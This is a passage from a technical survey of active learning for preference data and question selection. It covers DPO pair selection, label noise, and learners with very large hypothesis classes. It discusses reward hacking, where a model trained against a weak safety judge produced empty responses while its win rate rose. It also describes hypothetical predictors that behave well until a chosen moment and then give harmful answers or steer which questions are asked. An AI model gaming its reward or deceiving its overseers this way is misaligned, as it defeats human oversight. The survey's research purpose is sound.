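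Much of the average gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model compares responses. Scores on it rose by 25.9 points with DRTS and 7.7 with random choice. Over the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 8.3 points and random choice 3.6. The new methods' advantage over random choice is less certain for reward models. In repeat runs with five random seeds, the two new methods had average gains of 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 for random choice in the main comparison.

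DeltaQwen gave the best fine-tuning result without any queries, so much of the benefit may come from the contrast between good and bad responses rather than from learning which questions to ask. However, it did poorly with two alternatives to DPO, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its using the same two models every time. Pairing a random strong model with a random weak one would give more variety and still need no queries. Comparing this method with DRTS would show how much active learning adds.

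### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies favored pairs with a large predicted difference, so this selection rule can't by itself explain why their results disagree. The most likely explanation is that they drew on different pools of responses. A 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 671-billion-parameter model often write responses of very different quality, and random pairing misses many of these contrasts. Several responses from one model are more alike, so a selection method has fewer large differences to find.

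The two studies also used different methods to predict the difference. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used the implied reward of the model being trained. At the start, that model is identical to its reference, so every implied reward is zero and the differences carry no information. Later, a large difference means that the model already strongly prefers one response in the pair. DPO adjusts the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the observed choice. If the implied rewards differ by 3 and the judge agrees with the model, p is 95% and the adjustment is only a tenth as large as for a pair the model can't rank. If the judge disagrees, the adjustment is large, whether the model or the judge is wrong.

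ActiveUltraFeedback's predictions came from networks built on an existing reward model, which already captured a good deal about quality. Its learner could therefore find pairs of responses that differed greatly in quality but that the language model had not yet learned to rank. The one-sixth figure excludes the preference data used to train that reward model.

The studies also differ in other ways. The online strategy discarded prompts on which the model's responses had low entropy, while ActiveUltraFeedback used every prompt. One study mainly measured win rates after 10,000 comparisons, and the other measured benchmark scores with up to 60,000. Running both selection strategies on both pools would show which difference matters most.

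ActiveUltraFeedback needs fewer labels but requires 30 responses to each prompt, so it suits a developer whose labels cost much more than computing. The researchers scored all the responses in advance to make their comparisons easier, but a real user would pay to label only the selected pairs.

The rule that near-ties carry the most information is about estimating a utility function, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of large gaps. Even for estimation, the most useful near-ties are trade-offs between very different options, whereas two excellent responses may differ in ways that hardly matter. Fine-tuning also aims to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, and a pair can help with this even when anyone could have predicted which response would be preferred.

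### Small budgets

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, studied much smaller budgets. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs, and the learner bought labels for 50. It scored each pair by

‖ ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂) ‖, measured relative to the pairs already chosen

The gradient ∇r is the direction to move the model's parameters in to raise a response's implied reward. The score is high when a comparison would change the model in a way that earlier comparisons have not. This is close to D-optimal design, with gradients in place of jar features. The program compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because the method would otherwise favor short responses.

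ActiveDPO generally produced higher average rewards than random choice and two other active methods. The tests covered summaries and long answers to questions, with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On one task with the largest model, the methods had nearly converged by the last round. The method by Muldrew and colleagues did worse than random choice on that model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the method's selection of pairs with large differences in implied reward, which are increasingly pairs the model already ranks correctly. This supports the explanation above for why a similar strategy failed in online training.

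The best data also depended on the model. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one model on different examples, then trained both on the same three sets of comparisons. One set produced the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. A dataset chosen for one model may therefore be a poor choice for its successor, as Lowell and colleagues found with text classifiers.

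*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines labels from GPT-5 with labels derived from the model's own answers. The model answers each mathematics or physics question eight times, and the method, CoAct, treats the most common answer as the better one and the least common as the worse. When agreement is high, CoAct usually trains the model on this label without checking it. In each round, it also requests 300 labels from GPT-5, which is given the correct answers. Some of these are for questions with low agreement, and others are for questions with high agreement that look unlike those the model is known to get right.

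The table shows accuracy after four rounds with Llama 3 8B. "Entropy and preference" is another strategy from Muldrew and colleagues. The fourth column leaves out CoAct's free labels and the new practice questions it generates.

| Test | Random choice | Entropy and preference | CoAct, bought labels only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 34.6% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
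| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.1% | 13.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Physics (WebInstruct) | 9.6% | 14.9% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct's choice of questions scored about zero to four points higher than random choice, but did worse than the older strategy on all three tests. Its overall lead therefore came from the free labels and extra questions. With Qwen3 4B, a stronger model, full CoAct beat random choice by 1.3, 4.8 and 9.8 points.

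The older strategy beat random choice in five of the six combinations of model and test, unlike the similar strategy in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Selection may work better for mathematics. When all eight answers to a question agree, no pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, so random choice wastes labels on pairs that a learner can easily skip.

### What flipped labels do

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimates of how often the preference labels used to train language models are wrong. The estimates were 19% to 37% for crowd workers on one benchmark and 21% to 37% for reward models on several tasks. To measure how wrong labels affect training, Gao, Alon and Metzler fine-tuned a small language model on comparisons with a known share of flipped labels. They used a larger reward model to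 define the right answers and evaluate the results.

According to the abstract, 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but this holds only when noise is already very high. Another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half its comparisons against the starting model. It made little difference whether the wrong labels were random or clustered on close pairs.

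A theorem in the CoAct paper helps explain this pattern: N labels with independent error rate ε are equivalent to (1 − 2ε)²N correct ones. At a 40% error rate, 100,000 labels are equivalent to 4,000 correct ones, which may still be enough, but the 1,200 labels that CoAct collected over four rounds would be equivalent to only 48. Like binary search, a method that saves labels therefore also loses some protection against wrong ones.

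Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, show that the structure of the data matters too. In their model, the prompts form two clusters, and the right choice is different in each. If the clusters are compact and far apart, training can tolerate error rates up to

1/2 − constant × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where γ measures how compact the clusters are. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 raises the middle factor from 3 to 21, so the learner needs roughly 49 times as many labels to tolerate the same error rate. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of flipped labels likewise depended on the structure of the data.

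This may be another reason why large gaps in quality worked well, but the link is only an analogy because Im and Li describe the separation between kinds of prompts, not between two responses to one prompt. A simpler reason is that a judge makes fewer mistakes on pairs that differ greatly in quality, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

### Correcting flips that depend on the content

Several existing corrections assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate a separate chance ε for each pair. They predict it from the lengths of the responses, how probable the language model finds them and the difference in implied reward. If the model gives the observed choice a probability of p, the correction treats the chance of seeing that label as

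(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

This changes how strongly each label affects training. Suppose the model gives the observed choice a 5% chance. Ordinary DPO gives that label a weight of 0.95 in the update, while the corrected method gives it 0.06 if the estimated chance of a flip is 30%. The label then has little effect on training, which helps if it is wrong but slows learning if it is right.

The team tested this by flipping up to 40% of labels according to a pattern in the content. With 40% flipped, Llama 3.1 8B trained with the correction predicted 79% of clean test choices correctly, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO and 67% for the best other method. Its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary DPO.

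The test favored the correction, because the program that flipped the labels used the same general kind of formula as the one that detected flips. The correction also can't represent a simple bias toward longer texts, because it uses the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which one is longer. It can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that they are wrong mainly when the better response is shorter.

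None of the five active learning studies varied the share of flipped labels in its main experiments. BAL-PM and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule were tested with real human inconsistency, but neither study could control its rate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared judges of different quality, and Xu, Parmar and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave similar results with and without the correct answers. These comparisons don't measure how quickly an active method's advantage shrinks as errors become more common. This matters in practice because crowd workers' answers erased that advantage in Zhou and Biyik's robotics experiments.

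Whether a judge is wrong also depends on whose preferences it is meant to match. On one benchmark, the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with people's choices 62.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between people. Even so, a method that needs fewer labels to learn this judge's preferences may not save as many when the goal is to learn people's preferences.

### When training moves the outputs

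Training against a reward model causes its own covariate shift, because the language model begins to write responses unlike those the reward model learned from. The scores become less reliable on these responses, and training favors any response that the reward model overrates.

In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with Beaver, a reward model for safety, as the judge. The average length of 16 sampled responses fell from 206 characters at the start to 59 after 200 steps, and after 500 steps all 16 were empty. Meanwhile, the win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. A model trained with another weak judge gave an irrelevant answer when asked what naphthalene does, saying that an election had not been rigged.

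Accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than nine points on average in six of the study's 27 settings with random choice, and in three with active selection. Active selection avoided the large drops that random choice produced in the harmlessness task, but it produced three in the instruction task. A few failed runs caused most of these losses, so three runs per setting are too few to show that active selection is safer.

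One remedy is to ask about the model's current outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did. ActiveDPO likewise has the model write new responses in every round. New queries can supply data the learner lacks, but they can't correct a respondent who is wrong about the new outputs. The Gemma run collected new labels throughout training, and Beaver still favored responses that were getting shorter. With judges from the GPT-5 family, no setting lost more than 0.1 points of benchmark accuracy on average.

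If the labeler and the evaluator share a flaw, the evaluation can also miss the damage that flaw causes. In ActiveDPO's experiments, the same reward model, trained on human choices, labeled the new responses and scored the final ones. If the language model had learned to exploit a flaw in that reward model, the result would have looked like an improvement in the scores.

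## Choosing questions when the set of hypotheses is very large

The methods so far search a list of hypotheses, a class with a simple form such as weighted sums, or a handful of neural networks. A system that predicts how a person would answer any question needs a much richer class. Finding a near-optimal plan of questions is NP-hard even when the hypotheses can be listed and the answers contain no errors. With the richer class, the learner may not even be able to find where its hypotheses disagree.

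### One human answer for every 100,000 predictions

Paul Christiano posed this as an open problem in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* on Arbital, a former website for explaining technical ideas. He wants to train a system to answer questions as a person would. Each day the system makes 100,000 predictions, and the person has time to answer one of the questions. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable. The problem is to choose the daily question to minimize the number of bad days.

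Christiano scores predictors by *log loss*, which is log₂(1/p) for each question, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the person's answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and 25% gives a loss of 2 bits. He assumes that a good predictor exists, and that the system's predictions are acceptable on any day when its expected loss is within 1 bit of the good predictor's. He also assumes that the system's total loss over any sequence of answered questions is at most 10 bits more than the good predictor's. A Bayesian learner meets this condition if it gives the good predictor a starting probability of at least 1 in 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

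Checking a random question each day can take a very long time. On a bad day, the system's excess loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit, so a random question may reveal as little as 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The total can't exceed 10 bits, which allows up to 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years.

Christiano doubts that any method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000. Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, each of which gives an unusual answer to a different question, and only the right hypothesis's unusual answer is correct. The learner predicts that answer wrongly every day until it happens to ask that question, and asking any other question rules out just one hypothesis. The same problem arises with the customer who may like any one of 1,000 jars. Christiano would be happy with a guarantee of this size, or with any limit that doesn't grow with the number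 of predictions.

The limit matters even more in a harder version of the problem, where the person answers a question by splitting it into smaller ones. To estimate how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits, the person might ask how many begin with 10 and how many with 11, then split each of those questions again. There is one prediction for every string of up to 100 digits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in total. An absurd answer about one string can make every total that depends on it wrong, and a random check would almost never find that answer.

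### What a list of hypotheses reveals

The problem is much easier if the learner keeps an explicit list of hypotheses with their probabilities. Each day, it asks the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Christiano notes that if hypotheses as good as the good predictor hold at least 1/1,000 of the total probability, standard techniques limit the number of bad days to 1,000. With error-free answers, the number is limited because each question on which the hypotheses disagree rules out at least one of them, and once the remaining hypotheses all agree, the learner makes no more mistakes.

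An opaque predictor gives only its overall probabilities. A prediction of 50% could mean that half its hypotheses predict yes with certainty and the other half no, in which case the answer provides one bit of information. It could also mean that every hypothesis assigns 50% to yes, in which case the answer provides none. The second term of expected information gain distinguishes these cases, but the learner can't calculate it from the overall probabilities.

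Christiano considers having the predictor search for questions that it will answer badly. But a bad score doesn't show that a good predictor would have done better. The useful quantity is the gap between their scores, and there is no clear way to estimate it from the predictor's own output.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) suggests using a joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions instead of separate hypotheses. The learner could then check how one answer would change its other predictions. If a yes at $9 would make a yes at $10 more likely, the answer at $9 isn't purely random. In the example with 1,024 hypotheses, though, each special question provides only about 0.011 bits of information, so the predictor's estimates would have to be extremely precise. Christiano also wants a method that works when the predictor's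 errors are adversarial, and such a predictor could be wrong about how its own predictions would change.

### Predictors that fail only in chosen situations

A very rich class of hypotheses can include programs that plan. One of these might imitate the person perfectly until a question comes up where a false answer would do great harm. Random checks would probably miss it. Looking for questions on which the hypotheses disagree would find it, but would also give it some control over what the learner asks. It could disagree about a strange question to get the learner to ask the person that question, which might itself be misleading or harmful.

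In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor assumes that one of several predictors is good and that the others may be arbitrarily bad. The system takes questions in the order they arrive. If the predictors with good records agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, uses that answer and scores every predictor against it. Because the system doesn't choose its questions, a bad predictor can't influence which ones come up, though it could still answer well until a particular question arrives and then answer badly.

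The system can still be forced to stop and ask at a bad moment. Taylor's partial solution is to look ahead for future questions on which the predictors will disagree. She would limit this search to a few candidates and give it no access to the predictors' internal workings, so that it can't find a question finely tuned to manipulate the person.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove guarantees for a similar learner when the person's answers are partly random. The learner keeps a set of its most probable hypotheses. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives that action, and asks the person with the remaining probability. For example, if the two hypotheses in the set give "yes" a 90% and a 60% chance, the learner says yes 60% of the time, says no 10% of the time and asks 30% of the time.

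In a toy example, the learner stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. It had 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked the agent 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, so questions must eventually become rare. But the limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help predict how many questions the learner will ask. The guarantee also requires the right hypothesis to be in the class.

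Christiano raised a further difficulty in a discussion of michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post about this paper by its first author. Suppose a learner has N hypotheses and faces N important decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses lead to the same disastrous action. On each of the others, only one wrong hypothesis gives an incorrect answer. The learner sees one hypothesis disagree with all the rest on every decision and can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the starting probability of the right hypothesis, rather than log(1/δ).

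Vanessa Kosoy replied with a learner that also uses a limit, ε, on the total starting probability of dangerous hypotheses. It adds up the weight behind each answer and asks only when neither side leads by more than ε. A larger lead can't be the work of dangerous hypotheses alone. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy estimates the number of questions at roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

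At first, each answer removes about half the remaining weight. Later, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this takes about 17 questions instead of up to 1,000.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions when the person always gives the same answer and the learner can run every hypothesis, but he and Cohen disagreed about the size of ε/δ. Cohen argued that a program that predicts correctly until it fails on purpose must contain both a way to predict correctly and a rule for when to stop, which should make it longer and therefore less probable than an honest one. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. He thinks ε/δ could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because a 100-bit difference between programs a trillion bits long would be unsurprising.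 No experiment has settled the disagreement. He also expects efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case running all the rivals could take far too much computation.

### Ambiguities that don't matter

A rich class of hypotheses causes trouble even when it contains no dangerous predictors. Taylor and colleagues retell a story, possibly a legend, about an army program that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. This is *inductive ambiguity*, in which the data fit several quite different rules. Taylor and colleagues want a learner that would detect the missing combinations and ask about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

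A learner that only refines its current rule won't look for other rules that fit the same data. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical learner that has settled on brightness as its rule and asks about random patterns of medium brightness. The answers help it locate the boundary of the wrong rule more precisely. It might be better to block the first rule, train again and see whether a different one also fits.

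However, a rich enough class always contains more rules that fit. Suppose the honey shop allows that a customer's limit may depend on any of 100 irrelevant facts, such as the wind direction or the color of the till. Each combination of facts is a separate hypothesis, so there are about 10³⁰ of them. If none of the facts changed during the questioning, the answers fit all of these hypotheses equally well. A learner that gives each fact a 50% chance of mattering scores a question about the wind at a full bit, the same as a question about whether the customer is allergic to honey. Nate Soares describes a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and whose programmers lose interest long before it asks whether people need brains.

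More realistic starting probabilities would help. If the wind has a 0.1% chance of mattering, a question about it would yield only 0.011 bits on average. But a question about an equally unlikely allergy would score just as low, even though a mistake could be fatal. The learner needs to know how likely each ambiguity is and how harmful a mistake about it would be, and a large hypothesis class doesn't provide either.

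Christiano commented on Arbital that a fairly sophisticated predictor could work out what a person would say about the competing rules, so the harder problem is getting the system to care about asking. The reply was that a system can't rely on knowing what people want while it is still learning what a "person" or a "want" is. It could use easier lessons to guide harder ones, but the first lessons would need special care.

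In an existing approach called *KWIK learning*, short for "knows what it knows", the learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks. This can limit the total number of questions even when the inputs shift. But Taylor and colleagues report that efficient versions exist only for simple hypothesis classes, such as short lists and linear rules with few features. When no hypothesis in the class is right, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives guarantees for avoiding catastrophes by asking, but these still require the class to have limited VC dimension or limited Littlestone dimension, a related measure.

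### What wrong answers add

The figures below come from arithmetic, not from the works above. Suppose the person gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, with independent errors, and the learner knows this. When the right hypothesis and a rival disagree on a question, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the right one by 9, and a wrong answer divides them by 9. Each answer therefore raises the log odds by an average of 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. No single answer can eliminate the rival, but even a rival that starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable would usually become less probable than the right hypothesis after about 40 such questions.

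Many rivals are harder to deal with than one very probable rival. In the example with 1,024 hypotheses, asking every special question once produces about 102 false alarms. Repeating the questions that raised them leaves about ten, and a third round leaves about one. The two extra rounds add only about a tenth to the number of questions. Each round also has a 10% chance of losing the question that matters, unless the learner reweights the hypotheses and returns to it. If the errors are persistent, repeating the questions removes none of the 102 false alarms, and the learner can't tell them from the real exception.

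Systematic errors can make the learner confident in the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a person wants the more accurate of two answers but usually picks the longer one. One hypothesis describes what the person wants, and a rival describes what the person picks. If ten pairs separate the two hypotheses, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 9, and nine of the ten choices favor the rival, the odds move toward the rival by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. An active learner becomes confident in the rival sooner because it looks for pairs that separate the hypotheses. The rival is the wrong hypothesis for a developer who wants to know what the person prefers, though it would be the right one in Christiano's problem, where the goal is to predict what the person says.

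### Counterexamples and questions about whole groups

A learner can start with a small class and enlarge it only when necessary. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, arrange hypothesis classes from simple to complex and add a new type of question:

1. Ask the respondent for a case that every remaining hypothesis in the current class gets wrong.
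2. If the respondent finds one, move to the simplest class that can fit all the answers so far.
3. Ask ordinary questions about cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when there is no counterexample and little disagreement left.

For the customer who refuses honey under $6 or over $11, binary search reports a limit of $11. If the shop asks whether this rule is ever wrong, she can say that she would refuse a $3 jar. No rule with only an upper limit fits both that answer and her earlier ones, so the shop considers rules with a lower and an upper limit. If the shop doesn't know any price she accepts, finding the range can take on the order of 1/ε ordinary questions, where ε is the target error. With one such price, the shop can find both ends by binary search, and the number of questions grows only with log(1/ε).

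Starting with a small class also lets the learner ignore the wind until some answer can't be explained without it. But the theorems require every counterexample to agree with the best rule, even in the version where ordinary answers can be wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider this reasonable because the respondent can choose a clear case. However, a rater biased toward long texts might sincerely offer a long, inaccurate answer as a counterexample to a rule that favors accuracy. The learner would then enlarge its class until it could copy the bias. A respondent also can't point out a failure that nobody has noticed.

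The learner can also ask about whole groups of cases. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) let it ask whether every case in a region has a particular answer. If a customer likes at most one of 1,000 jars, asking whether she dislikes all of the first 500 halves the number left to consider, and about ten such questions find the jar she likes, if there is one. Suppose instead that an unknown straight line separates points on a page by their answers. Two other lines can cut the points into four equal groups, and the unknown line can't cross all four, so at most eight questions settle a quarter of the points.

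Kontonis and colleagues prove that on the order of d log n region questions are enough to label n cases when the class has VC dimension d. For some classes, though, using a noticeably simpler set of regions makes the number of questions grow as a power of n. Their general method takes too long to run, but they give fast methods for ranges, boxes and linear rules.

In principle, region questions could find a single bad prediction among 100,000 in about 17 steps. But to answer the first question, a person would have to check 50,000 predictions, which is the work the system is supposed to save. And if the person wrongly says that a group contains no exceptions, the learner never searches that group again and so misses them.

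### A few networks in place of every hypothesis

When the hypotheses are neural networks, the most common uncertainty-based method, according to Zhou and Biyik, is to train several networks and choose comparisons on which they disagree. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) notes that developers often reduce computation by training several small output layers, or heads, on one shared network.

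A small sample can miss a rare hypothesis. If 1% of the networks that fit the data would fail in some situation, a random set of five includes one of them about 5% of the time. Real ensembles are less varied than a random sample because their members usually share a design and training data. Members that also share most of a network can't disagree about anything the shared part leaves out. For example, if the shared part encodes brightness but not the shape of a tank, every member will rely on brightness.

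*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested how well disagreement identifies the worst errors in models that predict what will happen after an action. It compared five copies trained from different random starting points. In situations like those in training, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error. When the actions were random, the correlation was only 0.03. Combining disagreement with a measure of how familiar the situation was gave a better ranking overall. These models don't predict preferences, but the result is relevant to any learner that uses disagreement to find its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, where questions are most needed.

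### Hypotheses written in words

A language model can write hypotheses as sentences, such as "she avoids cheap honey because she thinks it is diluted." In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), models learned people's preferences by asking open-ended questions and inventing borderline cases for people to judge. More recent methods also explicitly calculate how useful each question is.

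In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) have a model propose a varied set of hypotheses and discard those that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes questions, estimates what the answers would be if each remaining hypothesis were true, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They tested the method on 20 Questions, with a second model answering. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target, over 100 games per row.

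| Target | Asking without a method | Splitting hypotheses evenly | BED-LLM | BED-LLM without discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% | 25% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% | 52% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% | 19% |

Across six models, BED-LLM beat asking questions without a method by 37.4 points on average. The last column shows why the discarding step matters. Language models tend to concentrate on a few hypotheses and often propose ones that earlier answers have ruled out, especially late in the game. But with discarding, as in binary search, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis.

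BED-LLM also learned the film tastes of 200 simulated users better than asking without a method did, using five multiple-choice questions. Choosing the questions with the least predictable answers was no improvement over asking without a method.

Other methods keep weights on their written hypotheses. *HyperTrace* (2026) tracks five descriptions of a user. A language model scores the available responses under each description, and the descriptions that better predict the user's choice gain weight. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) has a model revise each hypothesis. The method always accepts a revision that explains the latest data better. If a revision explains the data half as well, the method accepts it half the time. In both methods, a hypothesis can survive one conflicting answer.

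Written hypotheses may help with inductive ambiguity. Language models learn from text in which people discuss allergies and prices far more often than how the wind affects their taste in honey, so they are more likely to propose the ambiguities that matter. They can also state a suspected bias, such as one toward longer answers, and ask a rater whether length is valuable in itself. But a learner with five written hypotheses can't give weight to one that the model never proposes.

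*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the stakes. Its assistant, REVOIR, estimates how much better it could serve the user after hearing the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If two hypotheses about a customer lead to the same recommendation, a question that separates them has no value to the assistant, even if the answer would provide a full bit of information.

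In cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that used information gain was nearly as accurate as the original but asked more questions.

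REVOIR evaluates questions only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after another one. In the example with the misread form, the check question would score zero because it changes no decision by itself. REVOIR also relies on the language model's own estimates of the stakes.

All the users in both studies were simulated, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked part of their simulation against human judgments. People agreed with it about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences language models express depend on how the question is worded and which model answers, and it recommends checking them against human judgments where possible. Methods that score written hypotheses are vulnerable to this problem because they use a language model to predict how a person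 with each set of preferences would answer. If rewording a question changes the prediction, it can also change which question the learner selects and what it infers from the answer.
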